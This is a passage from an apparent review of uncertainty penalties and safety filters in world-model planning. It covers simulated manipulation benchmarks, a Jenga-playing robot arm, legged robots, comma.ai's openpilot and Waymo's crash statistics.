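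*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* removed the effect of practice by training on a fixed set of 500 recorded episodes per task. The episodes came from five stages of another agent's training and ranged from random movements to expert ones. The planner again averaged rewards without subtracting a penalty. For networks that make a single prediction, using an ensemble doubled the reward on the ball-in-cup task. On the other tasks it raised the reward by up to 20%, which had little visible effect on whether the robot completed the task.

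Using more than five networks improved results only marginally, and the paper does not establish whether the ensemble would still outperform a single network with the same computing budget. Here too, the planner's own search produced the unfamiliar states.

### A hidden penalty in image-based planning

Many recent world models work from camera images. An encoder turns each image into a *latent state*, a long list of numbers, and the model predicts how an action changes this state. The user supplies an image of the goal, and the task cost is the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal's latent state. DINO-WM uses an existing image encoder, DINOv2, while the smaller LeWorldModel (LeWM) learns its own.

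Both usually plan with the *cross-entropy method*. The planner samples a few hundred action sequences, keeps the best tenth or so, samples new sequences near those, and repeats this perhaps 30 times. Two common manipulation tests are PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, and Cube, where an arm moves a cube.

With a squared-distance cost, averaging already includes a penalty for disagreement. Suppose the goal is at 0, and two models predict that a block will stop at 1 and 3. Their costs are 1 and 9, which average 5. The average prediction is 2, and its cost is only 4. The difference of 1 is the variance of the two predictions. In general,

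average of ‖zₖ − g‖² = ‖z̄ − g‖² + U,

where zₖ is model k's predicted final state, z̄ is the average prediction, g is the goal and U is the variance, summed over all the numbers in the state. Averaging the models' costs is therefore the same as scoring their average prediction with a penalty weight of 1.

### 5,000 attempts at each penalty weight

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop Thinking*, varied the weight λ of this penalty in LeWM. They ran the model four times with different dropout masks, scored the average prediction, and added λ times the variance. The table gives success rates in percent. At negative weights, the planner favors plans on which the four runs disagree.

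| Penalty weight λ | PushT | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 8.2 | 54.7 |
| −10 | 31.6 | 64.2 |
| −3 | 70.1 | 67.6 |
| 0 | 86.2 | 67.6 |
| 3 | 87.7 | 68.7 |
| 10 | 87.4 | 69.5 |
| 20 | 86.4 | 69.1 |
| 50 | 81.7 | 69.0 |

The largest gains were 1.4 percentage points on PushT and 1.9 on Cube. If the 5,000 attempts at each weight were independent, both gains are about two standard errors and probably real. Picking the best of four weights also makes the gains look slightly larger than they are. At a weight of 50, the penalty reduced success on PushT by 4.5 points.

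Seeking disagreement hurt far more than avoiding it helped, so the dropout estimate must contain some information about bad plans, at least on PushT. The gains were probably small because the planner already avoided most of those plans without a penalty.

The penalty also had little opportunity to affect planning in this test. Both models had learned from expert demonstrations, and the starting positions and goals came from the available datasets, possibly including the training data. Zhang and colleagues didn't create an unfamiliar condition for either manipulation task.

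### Averaging against penalizing, with the same three models

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, made the most direct comparison. They continued training a released world model three times with different random seeds. Each of the resulting models scored the same 128 candidate plans, and the researchers put the scores on a common scale. They then ranked the plans by

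average score + λ × standard deviation of the scores,

where lower is better. They also executed every candidate in the simulator, so they knew which plan each rule should have chosen.

They repeated this for 18 combinations of world model, task and training method, half of which involved PushT or Cube. The table shows the gain over using one of the three models, on a scale where 100 points equals the full gap between the original model's choices and choices based on the true outcomes.

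| Penalty weight λ | Combinations that improved | Median gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (averaging only) | 16 of 18 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 14 of 18 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 12 of 18 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 11 of 18 | 0.7 |

Every increase in the penalty made the choices worse. This may be because the costs are squared distances, so averaging them already penalizes disagreement about the final state.

The result reversed when the planner controlled the robot throughout a PushT attempt. Single models succeeded in 89.6% of attempts, averaging raised this to 90.8%, and adding the penalty raised it to 92.0%. The penalty's 1.2-point gain amounts to only three of the 250 test scenes, and Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues made this comparison only on PushT. A single model with three times as many candidates reached 89.3%, which suggests that combining models helps more than expanding the search with one.

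The three models were also too similar for their disagreement to be very informative. On PushT with LeWM, the correlation between their errors on the best plans was about 0.8. At that correlation, averaging three models reduces the typical error by only 7%, compared with 42% if their errors were independent. With DINO-WM, the correlation was 0.99. All three had started from the same released model, so the disagreement between models trained separately from scratch might be more informative.

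Models trained by different methods shared less of their error. Averaging them gave a larger gain for all six pairs of model and task, although no individual difference was significant. As in the other ensemble tests, any unfamiliar states arose only during planning.

### Penalizing states that look unfamiliar

A planner can also penalize novelty without an ensemble. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, added a *variational autoencoder* to DINO-WM. This is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. They trained it on the same images as the world model, so it should reconstruct familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. The cost of a plan becomes

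C = distance to the goal + w · Σₜ ‖zₜ − yₜ‖²,

where zₜ is the predicted state at step t, yₜ is its reconstruction, and w is the penalty weight. (In the code, the squared differences are averages rather than sums.) A plan that passes through a strange state costs more even if it ends at the goal.

The experiments covered three tasks, in which a simulated arm pushed small particles, pushed a rope or moved a piece of cloth. The paper reports how far the objects ended from their goal arrangement, rather than success rates. It measures this with the *Chamfer distance*, which compares each particle with the nearest one in the other arrangement. Lower values are better, and they are comparable only within a row.

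| Task | Training data | w = 0 | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 100 runs of 20 frames | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1,000 runs of 20 frames | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 100 runs of 5 frames | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

At the best weight for each task, the penalty reduced the distance by 7% for particles, 27% for rope and 42% for cloth. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because Jing and Boularias identified the best weights from the same sweep that produced these results. The cloth results also rise and fall as the weight increases, which suggests a lot of noise. Each number is an average over five scenes.

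The penalty reduced the distance at every tested weight for both rope and cloth. That is encouraging, but all four comparisons for a task use the same five unpenalized runs, so if those runs happened to go badly, every weight would look helpful.

Jing and Boularias deliberately used small training sets of random actions, so this test comes closer to the situation the penalty is meant for. But they didn't hold out any particular kind of state. They also used only one amount of data per task, so the experiment doesn't measure how the benefit changes as data become scarcer.

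### Bad plans that look familiar

A novelty detector can fail if the world model wrongly predicts that a bad plan leads to an ordinary-looking state. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) found many such plans. They ran the cross-entropy method for 30 rounds and executed the current plan in the simulator after each round. On the Cube task with the LeWM world model, at least one round produced a successful plan for each of 152 problems out of 200, but the final plan failed on 25 of those 152. The predicted cost kept falling while the plans got worse.

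This was less common on PushT. The final plan lost 15 of 178 solved problems with LeWM and none of 46 with DINO-WM. Manipulation planners therefore don't always exploit errors in their models severely, even without a penalty.

For 95% of the failing Cube plans, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be. Distance to the nearest training state scored 0.46 at separating failing plans from successful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.63.

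This is compatible with the rope and cloth results. Tian and colleagues used released models rather than deliberately undertrained ones, and they scored plans from a search without a novelty penalty. Adding a penalty changes which plans the search finds. Still, their result shows that a wrong prediction can look normal.

One proposed method checks whether the predicted movement matches the planned actions. The model predicts one state for every five actions, and a small separate network estimates the total of those actions from the states before and after. If the planned actions add up to a 10 cm push but the network estimates 4 cm from the predicted states, the planner penalizes the mismatch. With frequent replanning, this raised success on Cube from 70% to 81%. The penalty measures inconsistency rather than uncertainty, so it needs no ensemble, and it added at most 3.1% to planning time.

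### Unfamiliar conditions created on purpose

*How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) introduced shifts such as rotations and changes in gain, which is how strongly a robot responds to a command. These shifts lowered DINO-WM's success rate from 78% to 54% on PushT and from 50% to 36% on Cube. With a system that detected and corrected for the shifts, success rates recovered to 72% on PushT and 43% on Cube.

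An uncertainty penalty might not help in this case. If the images and commands look normal, every network can confidently predict the robot's old response. And if every plan is affected, avoiding the most uncertain ones won't restore the robot's normal behavior.

Zhang and colleagues studied navigation rather than manipulation. They removed from the training data every recording in which the robot entered one corner of a two-room arena, then placed goals in that corner. The uncertainty penalty raised success by 20 percentage points with one trained model and lowered it by 4 points with another. Updating the model while the robot moved raised success with both, from 55% to 69% and from 37% to 56%. The robot had to enter the unfamiliar corner to reach its goal, so learning about the corner was more useful than avoiding it.

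Sometimes a robot has to seek out uncertainty to find its goal. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) reports a test in which a simulated robot had to reach a kitchen fridge that was often out of view. At a starting distance of 1.26 m, adding a reward for uncertainty to the planner raised the success rate from 46.7% to 80.0%. The comparison didn't include an uncertainty penalty, but a strong one might discourage a robot arm from looking for an object behind a box.

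## Manipulation on physical robots

One strong result from physical robot arms supports limiting a world model's uncertainty. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences of actions that had toppled a Jenga tower. The tower fell in 82% of the replays when a safety filter ignored uncertainty, and in 8% when the filter took it into account. But their filter imposes a hard limit, and there is much less evidence for a weighted penalty on real arms. An early experiment set the penalty weight to zero on the physical robot, and the best recent trials used legged robots, not arms.

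### Pushing a box with the penalty switched off

*Uncertainty Averse Pushing with Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Arruda, Mathew and colleagues, 2017) describes a Baxter robot that pushed a box to a chosen position and orientation. The robot first collected data from 326 random pushes. An ensemble of ten small networks then learned to predict how far a push would move and turn the box, given the push's direction and point of contact.

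The planner uses model-predictive path integral control (MPPI), a form of MPC that averages many sampled plans:

1. The planner makes 150 random variations of its current plan, which covers the next two pushes.
2. The ensemble predicts where each variation would leave the box, and the planner adds up the costs.
3. Each variation gets a weight of e^(−S/T), where S is its total cost and T is a constant called the temperature. The plan then moves toward the weighted average of the variations.
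4. After repeating this about 20 times with smaller and smaller variations, the robot makes the first push, observes the box and plans again.

The cost of each step is the squared distance to the goal plus λσ, where σ is the model's uncertainty and λ is the penalty weight. Arruda and colleagues calculate σ from

σ² = average of the networks' own predicted variances + variance of their mean predictions.

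The penalty includes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so the planner avoids pushes whose results depend on tiny differences in friction and pushes it has never tried.

The invented example below compares two variations at a temperature of 1. One moves the box straight through a region with little data, and the other moves it around that region.

| Plan | Distance cost | Uncertainty σ | Share of the average at λ = 0 | Share at λ = 115 |
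|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1.0 | 0.020 | 62% | 23% |
| Detour | 1.5 | 0.005 | 38% | 77% |

Arruda and colleagues used a weight of 115 in simulation, but on the physical robot they set λ to 0. The hardware experiment therefore tests planning with a learned model, without any penalty on uncertainty. It compared the ensemble with a Gaussian process and with Box2D, an ordinary physics simulator. The results table lists one run from each of two starting positions, where the cost combines the errors in position and orientation:

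| Model | Start | Cost before | Cost after | Pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box2D | 1 | 0.800 | 0.112 | 13 |
| Ensemble | 1 | 0.795 | 0.057 | 8 |
| Gaussian process | 1 | 0.764 | 0.255 | 12 |
| Box2D | 2 | 0.766 | 0.097 | 12 |
| Ensemble | 2 | 0.768 | 0.079 | 8 |
| Gaussian process | 2 | 0.729 | 0.072 | 9 |

The ensemble needed the fewest pushes both times, but six runs are too few to rank the models, and Arruda and colleagues see no clear difference between them. They also gave the box's orientation little weight in the planner's objective, penalizing a 90° error only as much as a position error of about 13 cm.

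In their abstract, Arruda and colleagues report demonstrating the method on a real robot, but they report paths that avoid uncertainty only in simulation. They explain that those paths need a much larger workspace, and that the robot sometimes couldn't find joint positions for the planned pushes. An uncertainty penalty can cause the same problem on any arm, because it can favor a detour through familiar states that the arm can't reach.

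In simulation, the penalty made the box go around the uncertain region instead of straight to its goal. The penalty applied only to the first 150 pushes, after which λ dropped to 0. Arruda and colleagues describe the tradeoff between reaching the goal and avoiding uncertainty as hard to tune, so they tried a two-stage planner. It first bends a straight path toward lower uncertainty while keeping both ends fixed, then follows that path with no penalty. They report that this worked significantly better but give no success rates for either version. The simulated pushes also went through the box's center of rotation, so the box never turned, which makes the task much easier than pushing a box on a real table.

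### Turning two balls in a real hand

Nagabandi and colleagues also tested PDDM, their planner for the simulated hand, on a physical Shadow Hand with 24 joints. The task was again to rotate two loose balls, and the planner still averaged the reward over its ensemble and did not penalize disagreement.

The hand learned entirely from real-world practice. A camera tracked the balls with an average error of 5 mm, and the planner chose a new action ten times a second. Each attempt lasted up to ten seconds and ended early if a ball fell. Dropped balls rolled down a ramp to a fixed spot, where a second robot arm picked them up and put them back in the palm.

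After less than two hours of training, the hand could turn the balls by 90° about 100% of the time. With four hours of data in total, it succeeded on about 54% of 180° turns. Progress was fastest in the first hour and a half. After that, the hand had to learn to pass a ball from the little finger to the thumb. For part of that movement, no finger controls the ball directly, and the hand can guide it only by moving the wrist.

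The manipulation is impressive, but the hardware test did not measure how much the ensemble contributed, because Nagabandi and colleagues compared ensemble sizes only in simulation. The physical hand could also learn from its mistakes, since a drop delayed it by only a few seconds. A robot handling glassware would need more caution built in before its first attempt.

PDDM also shows that a small ensemble can run in real time on a manipulation task. With the settings listed for the ball task, the planner makes 14,700 predictions for each action (700 sequences of seven steps, with three networks) within a tenth of a second. Each network has only two layers of 500 units and receives the positions of the balls instead of camera images, so running in real time would be much harder for a planner that works from images.

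### A safety filter for a Jenga-playing arm

The filter designed by Seo and colleagues works from images. In the hardware test, a Franka Research 3 arm had to pull a block out of a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data consisted of 720 recorded runs. The arm succeeded in 480, the tower collapsed in 90, and in the other 150 the arm moved randomly without touching the tower.

While the arm is moving, the filter repeats these steps:

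1. An encoder compresses two camera images and the arm's own position into a latent state z.
2. A human operator or a policy proposes an action, and the world model predicts the next latent state.
3. Five separate networks predict that state too, and the filter calculates their disagreement u.
4. A value function V estimates whether the arm could still avoid failure after the proposed action.
5. If V is above a small safety threshold, the arm executes the action.
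6. Otherwise, a fallback policy supplies a safer action. In an extended version, the robot stops if the five networks disagree too much about the fallback action as well.

The value function depends on a safety margin,

m = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}.

Here ℓ comes from a classifier trained on labelled collapses and is negative when the tower has fallen, ε is the limit on uncertainty, and κ is a positive scaling constant. The margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if the model is too uncertain about it.

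Seo and colleagues train V and the fallback policy inside the world model, using

V(z) = (1 − γ)m(z) + γ · min{m(z), maxₐ V(z′)},

where z′ is the state that follows action a. When the discount γ is close to 1, V is approximately the lowest margin the arm will reach from here, even if it acts as safely as it can from now on. A negative V means that failure is no longer avoidable according to the model.

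This differs from the penalty C + λU, which adds up costs along a plan. Two comfortable steps can compensate for a dangerous one in a sum, but a tower that has fallen stays down. Suppose the best available plan has these invented values, with ε at 0.5 and κ at 1:

| Step | Classifier's margin ℓ | Disagreement u | ε − u | Combined margin m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
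| 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A filter that uses only the classifier allows the plan, since the lowest margin is 0.7. The uncertainty-aware filter blocks it because the combined margin falls to −0.1 at step 2. The good value at step 3 doesn't show that the plan is safe, because a model operating outside its training data may wrongly predict a standing tower.

For the same reason, the filter measures uncertainty about a state and an action together. Seo and colleagues compared this with measuring uncertainty about the state alone on a simulated car, using a statistical model of how common each situation was in the training data. The filter separated safe from unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 92% when the model used both the state and the action, and 77% when it used only the state. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe ones, so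 guessing scores 50%.

### Measuring disagreement and setting the limit

Each of the five networks predicts the next state as a bell curve with its own center and width. The filter calculates

u = H(average of the five curves) − average of H(each curve),

where H is a form of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all five networks predict the same wide curve, the two terms are equal and u is zero. The outcome is then unpredictable, but the networks agree about how unpredictable it is. If they predict narrow curves in different places, the average of the curves is much more spread out than any single one, and u is high.

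Five equally wide curves that don't overlap give u = ln 5, or about 1.61, however far apart they are. This doesn't matter for a filter that only has to detect when u crosses a limit, but it would be a drawback for a weighted penalty, which should distinguish bad plans from terrible ones.

The limit comes from *conformal prediction*, a method for choosing thresholds from held-out data. For Jenga, Seo and colleagues set aside 30 ordinary runs. For each run, they found the value that 90% of its steps stayed below, and they used the 28th smallest of these 30 values as ε. If future runs resemble the recorded ones, at least 90% of them should have at least 90% of their steps under the limit.

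An engineer can therefore choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, although the rate is approximate with only 30 runs. There is about a 4% chance that fewer than 80% of future runs will meet the standard. More importantly, the guarantee covers only familiar behavior. It provides no lower bound on the share of dangerous actions the filter will catch, because nobody can collect a representative sample of situations the robot has never seen.

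Small changes to the limit can greatly reduce accuracy. On the simulated car, the calibrated limit gave a balanced accuracy of 94%. Raising the limit by 0.3 reduced accuracy to 71%, and lowering it by 0.3 reduced accuracy to 90%.

### Fifty collapses, replayed

Seo and colleagues first let a human operator control the arm with the filter running. The operator could tilt and pull blocks freely, and the filter intervened when erratic movements threatened the tower. For a measured comparison, they took 50 action sequences that had ended in a collapse and sent each one to the arm again, once with each filter:

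| Filter | Collapses | 95% confidence interval | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 41 of 50 (82%) | 69–91% | 8% |
| Classifier and uncertainty limit | 4 of 50 (8%) | 2–19% | 19% |

(The intervals are exact binomial ones. The paper's column for replaced actions contains 0.08 and 0.19 under a percent sign, which are presumably fractions.)

This difference is far too large to be due to chance. The comparison was also fair to the simpler filter, because Seo and colleagues gave it a higher safety threshold, 0.2 instead of 0.05, to offset its inflated safety estimates. The filter still intervened too late, and it chose uncertain fallback actions because it overestimated their safety.

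The world model's average loss, which measures how badly it fits a run, provides some independent evidence about off-distribution excursions. The loss was 28.5 with the uncertainty limit and 33.3 without it. This reduction is more informative than a lower u would be, because the filter restricts disagreement and not the loss. However, the reduction is much smaller than the difference in collapses, and the values varied widely between runs.

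However, the size of the benefit depends heavily on how the researchers chose the test. All 50 sequences had toppled the tower before, so a filter that blocks most unusual movements would score well, but a real operator makes many safe movements for every dangerous one. The replays also can't measure task success, because a recorded sequence continues whatever the filter does. The researchers didn't replay the sequences without a filter either. If a sequence that toppled the tower once does so again only about four times in five, the classifier-only filter may not have prevented any falls.

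In the simulated car, the measured benefit of the uncertainty limit depended on the test cases. Over roughly 10,000 safe starting positions, the car stayed safe in 98% of runs without the limit and 97% with it. Seo and colleagues then looked at 181 harder starts, in which the car pointed toward the obstacle. These were rare, but the limit raised the safety rate in them from 63% to 82%.

The Jenga blocks were also arranged the same way in every run, apart from small differences in position. Seo and colleagues say the filter can't reliably protect a tower with an entirely different arrangement, but can detect that the arrangement is unfamiliar and stop. In their demonstrations, the filter kept working when the target block changed color and stopped when the images changed more drastically.

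The filter can also miss errors that the five networks share. The networks all learn to predict the encoder's latent states, so if the encoder doesn't represent a slight lean in the tower, none of their predictions will account for it.

### Which kind of uncertainty to limit

Seo and colleagues compared several uncertainty estimates in their simulated block-pulling task, described earlier, with 1,000 starting positions for each. The classifier stayed in place throughout. The figures are percentages:

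| What the filter limits | Failed | Unfinished | Succeeded | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between whole bell curves (u) | 20 | 8 | 72 | 38 |
| Variance of the networks' mean predictions | 18 | 28 | 54 | 51 |
| Largest variance any network predicts | 25 | 11 | 64 | 39 |
| Rarity of the state and action | 24 | 10 | 66 | 28 |

Limiting the variance of the mean predictions prevented about as many failures as limiting u; the two-point difference is within chance. But it left 28% of attempts unfinished, compared with 8% when limiting u. Seo and colleagues attribute this to aleatoric uncertainty, which makes the filter intervene when the outcome is random but familiar.

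Many researchers treat that variance as the standard estimate of epistemic uncertainty, while Seo and colleagues call it total uncertainty. Both descriptions can be partly right. The variance would disappear with unlimited data because the networks' means would converge, but when data is limited, noisy outcomes raise it by pushing the means apart, even in familiar situations.

COMBO, an offline method that lowers its value estimates for actions outside the data but doesn't estimate uncertainty, did worse. It replaced 55% of the policy's actions without reducing the policy's failure rate.

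### How the benefit changes with more data

An uncertainty limit should matter less as the training data cover more of the dangerous states. Seo and colleagues tested this on the simulated car. They started with 1,000 expert drives that never entered an unsafe state and added random drives, some of which hit the obstacle. The table gives each filter's balanced accuracy at separating safe from unsafe states:

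| Random drives added | Without the uncertainty limit (%) | With the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 84 |
| 10 | 79 | 93 |
| 50 | 84 | 93 |
| 100 | 75 | 92 |
| 500 | 97 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 97 | 97 |

With no examples of failure, the ordinary filter was no better than guessing, while the uncertainty-aware one was already fairly accurate. Ten random drives closed more than half of the gap, and with 500 the limit made no difference.

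Collecting more failures would therefore be a good substitute for estimating uncertainty when a car has to avoid one round obstacle. A Jenga tower can fall in many more ways, and the recordings contained only 90 collapses, which is probably why the limit helped so much there. Collecting 500 failures is also merely tedious with wooden blocks, but unacceptable if each failure damages an expensive machine.

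### A plain penalty on robots with legs

In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained policies offline to maximize reward minus a weighted uncertainty penalty, r − λu, as MOPO does. They ran the policies on two physical robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. To their knowledge, this was the first time a policy trained offline with an uncertainty penalty had performed full-scale tasks on a physical robot. Both robots walked, but the one manipulation task, reaching with a Franka arm, was run only in simulation.

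Here u is the variance of five networks' mean predictions, the quantity that made Seo and colleagues' filter too cautious. The networks share the layers that process the robot's recent history and differ only in their final layers, so they can make the same errors. Even so, u rose with the actual error when the model predicted the ANYmal's movements without feedback.

A policy has plenty of opportunity to exploit the model during training. Each round runs 4,096 imagined robots for 100 steps, and training lasts up to 2,500 rounds. The maximum is about a billion steps, or roughly 240 days of imagined walking at 50 steps per second. One experiment used only one hour of real data.

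The choice of λ visibly affected the policies. A weight of 1 worked well in the tests with the ANYmal. The project page from ETH Zurich describes, only in words, how other settings performed on hardware. When the penalty was too weak, the robots walked unsteadily, collided with things or stopped being able to walk at all, although the model predicted high returns. They often stood still or made small, ineffective movements when it was too strong.

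The project page and the paper's abstract also differ somewhat on overall performance. The project page describes the results as comparable to those of strong methods that learn by practicing online. According to the abstract, adding real data to the model's training produces policies that surpass such methods when they are trained only in simulation. The two claims are compatible, but under the stronger one, real data contributes to the performance as well as the penalty.

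The hour of real data came from an ANYmal that walked around a marked area under a competent policy and never fell. Li and colleagues trained a new policy from these recordings alone, and it could control the robot, but the penalty wasn't enough to make training fully stable. Their reward depends on when the feet and knees touch the ground, and the real recordings had no labels for that, so the model had to estimate part of the reward. MOPO's proof assumes the reward is known. Adding simulated data with contact labels made the policies more reliable.

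The uncertainty penalty helped the simulated arm less than the legged robots. Li and colleagues report that methods without the penalty did well at reaching when the data covered the task, but led to collisions and falls on the simulated legged robots. This may be because a walking robot is always close to falling over, so small errors in the model matter at every step. An arm moving through empty air has much more room for error, at least until it touches something.

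### What a few attempts can establish

Physical manipulation experiments are slow, and their results are often less certain than they look. For example, Nagabandi and colleagues' text gives a 54% success rate for the hand's 180° turn but not the number of attempts. If the hand succeeded in 7 of 13 attempts, the 95% confidence interval would run from 25% to 81%.

Comparing two planners takes even more attempts. If a planner without an uncertainty penalty succeeds in 8 of 15 attempts, a planner with the penalty would have to succeed in 14 of 15 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level (Fisher's exact test). With 13 successes, p would be 0.11.

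An experiment on a real arm would need about 9,400 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as small as the 1.9 points in the simulated Cube task. At 30 seconds per attempt, including resetting the objects, it would take more than 150 hours of continuous operation. A benefit of this size could therefore exist on real arms without anyone having measured it.

Testing both versions on the same cases can reduce the number of attempts needed, as in the Jenga replays. Automatic resets also make larger tests more practical. Nagabandi and colleagues used a second arm to return the balls, and that setup would have been well suited to comparing the planner with and without a penalty for disagreement.

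It is also unclear how these methods compare with simple imitation on the same robots. Arruda and colleagues compared three models for one planner, Seo and colleagues compared filters, and Li and colleagues compared forms of reinforcement learning, but none included a policy trained only to copy successful demonstrations. Imitation over many steps performed almost as well as the uncertainty penalty in the 2019 highway experiment. It should also suit the Jenga task, which has 480 successful runs with a nearly identical tower to learn from. If a policy trained on those runs rarely knocked the tower over, adding the uncertainty limit would prevent few additional collapses.

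## Deployed systems, and how well tests predict them

comma.ai's driver-assistance product learned to steer inside a world model, but the company's account of the training describes no uncertainty penalty. Waymo's driverless fleet has driven enough miles for its crash rate to be measured, but that rate reflects the whole vehicle and can't isolate the effect of one term in a planner. Researchers therefore rely heavily on simulators to compare planners. Different simulated tests often rank planners similarly, but there is much less evidence that these rankings match performance on real roads.

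A company can train or test its cars with a world model without penalizing uncertainty. It can also use uncertainty to alert the driver or hand over control, which isn't an uncertainty penalty if the uncertainty doesn't affect which plan the car chooses.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep their cost functions private, so their products may penalize uncertainty even if public papers don't mention it. Inspecting a finished car might not reveal the penalty either. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) explains that a policy trained in a world model acts directly on current observations once it is deployed. If its developers had penalized uncertainty during training, as MPUR does, the car would have no separate component that showed it.

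### A product that learned to steer in a world model

Comma.ai develops openpilot, an open-source system that steers many production cars while the driver stays ready to take over. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained its steering policy, which they believe was the first deployed policy to be trained by driving in a world model.

The world model generates video. The standard version has 500 million parameters and learned from 400,000 one-minute recordings, or about 6,700 hours of driving. Policy training works as follows:

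1. The world model receives two seconds of recorded video and a one-second clip from a few seconds later in the same drive.
2. The policy, which can't see the later clip, chooses an action.
3. A separate vehicle model calculates the car's new position, including effects such as wind and delayed steering.
4. The world model generates what the camera would see from there.
5. A planning network that can see the later clip proposes a path back to where the human driver ended up.
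6. The policy learns to choose the action that this path requires.

The openpilot policy is trained to recover from its own mistakes, which one-step imitation of recordings can't teach. MPUR's unpenalized policies learned to reach black pictures because the model assigned them a low cost. The openpilot policy isn't trained to minimize a predicted task cost, so its training doesn't reward reaching such pictures. The method is closer to MPER, a 2019 method that imitated recorded drivers over many steps.

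A policy trained by imitation can still exploit its simulator. Goff and colleagues also built a simpler simulator, which shifts real images to show the view from a slightly different position. The shifted images contain visual flaws that depend on how far the car has moved from its recorded path. The policy learned to predict the correct action from these flaws, which real camera images would not contain. In response, Goff and colleagues added noise to the features the policy extracts from the images, limiting those features to roughly 700 bits of information. This discourages the policy from relying on small visual flaws and requires no estimate of uncertainty.

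The world model also responded too weakly to some movements. When Goff and colleagues moved the simulated car half a meter sideways, the generated video showed a smaller shift. This problem was worse in MPUR's world model.

The policy predicts five possible paths and a spread for each, which is a measure of its uncertainty. Goff and colleagues don't describe using these spreads to penalize plans or alert the driver.

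They compared three ways of training the policy, using closed-loop tests in the MetaDrive simulator and a set of held-out recordings:

| Training | Returned to a good lane position | Completed lane change | Path error on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recordings | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Practice with shifted images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| Practice in the world model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

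The policy with the lowest error on recordings drove by far the worst.

Goff and colleagues then deployed the two policies trained in simulators. Over about two months, 500 users made 47,047 trips with the policy trained on shifted images, keeping it engaged for 48.1% of the distance, and 40,026 trips with the policy trained in the world model, keeping it engaged for 52.5%. These figures show that people were willing to use both policies, but they don't measure safety. The policies controlled only the steering, while conventional radar-based cruise control handled the speed. The field data therefore provide little evidence about whether a learned policy would brake in time.

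### What fleet crash data measure

Waymo operates a ride-hailing service with cars that have no human driver. Its safety page reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 and gives these crash rates per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
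| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo derives the human rates from police records in its operating cities, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

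An outside organization, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) counts 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

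These rates combine the effects of Waymo's sensors, driving software, brakes and choice of where to operate. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that the comparison sets new cars with expensive sensors against an average human-driven fleet, which includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the results mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking rather than better driving software.

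Even if Waymo used an uncertainty penalty, the comparison with humans wouldn't show how much it helped. The company would have to run otherwise identical cars with and without it. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the cars would have to drive about 2.2 billion miles with each version, eight times the fleet's total mileage so far, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction at the 5% significance level. Detecting a 50% reduction would still take about 70 million miles per version. Counting near misses or hard braking would give an answer sooner, but a cautious planner could improve those measures without preventing many injuries.

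Rear-end crashes matter for cautious planners because a car that hesitates may be hit from behind. Waymo had 88 of these crashes, compared with the 169 its benchmark predicted. Its injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were much further below the benchmark, at 15 compared with 404. Log replay can produce rear-end crashes artificially, but real drivers sometimes hit the car ahead too. Waymo's figures count crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 could include some in which its own car hit another. The figures also don't show whether hesitation caused any of the crashes.

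### What 200 perfect drives would show

Most tests of uncertainty penalties cover far less driving than a fleet does. If a system fails each independent trial with probability p, it completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for small p, so after 200 trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.5%.

A 1.5% failure rate per drive may sound low, but human drivers have only 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, or about one every 246,000 miles. The table compares that rate with what perfect test results could establish:

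| Driving without a crash | Total miles | Upper bound per million miles | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 drives of 209 m, as in the highway tests | 26 | 115,000 | 28,000 |
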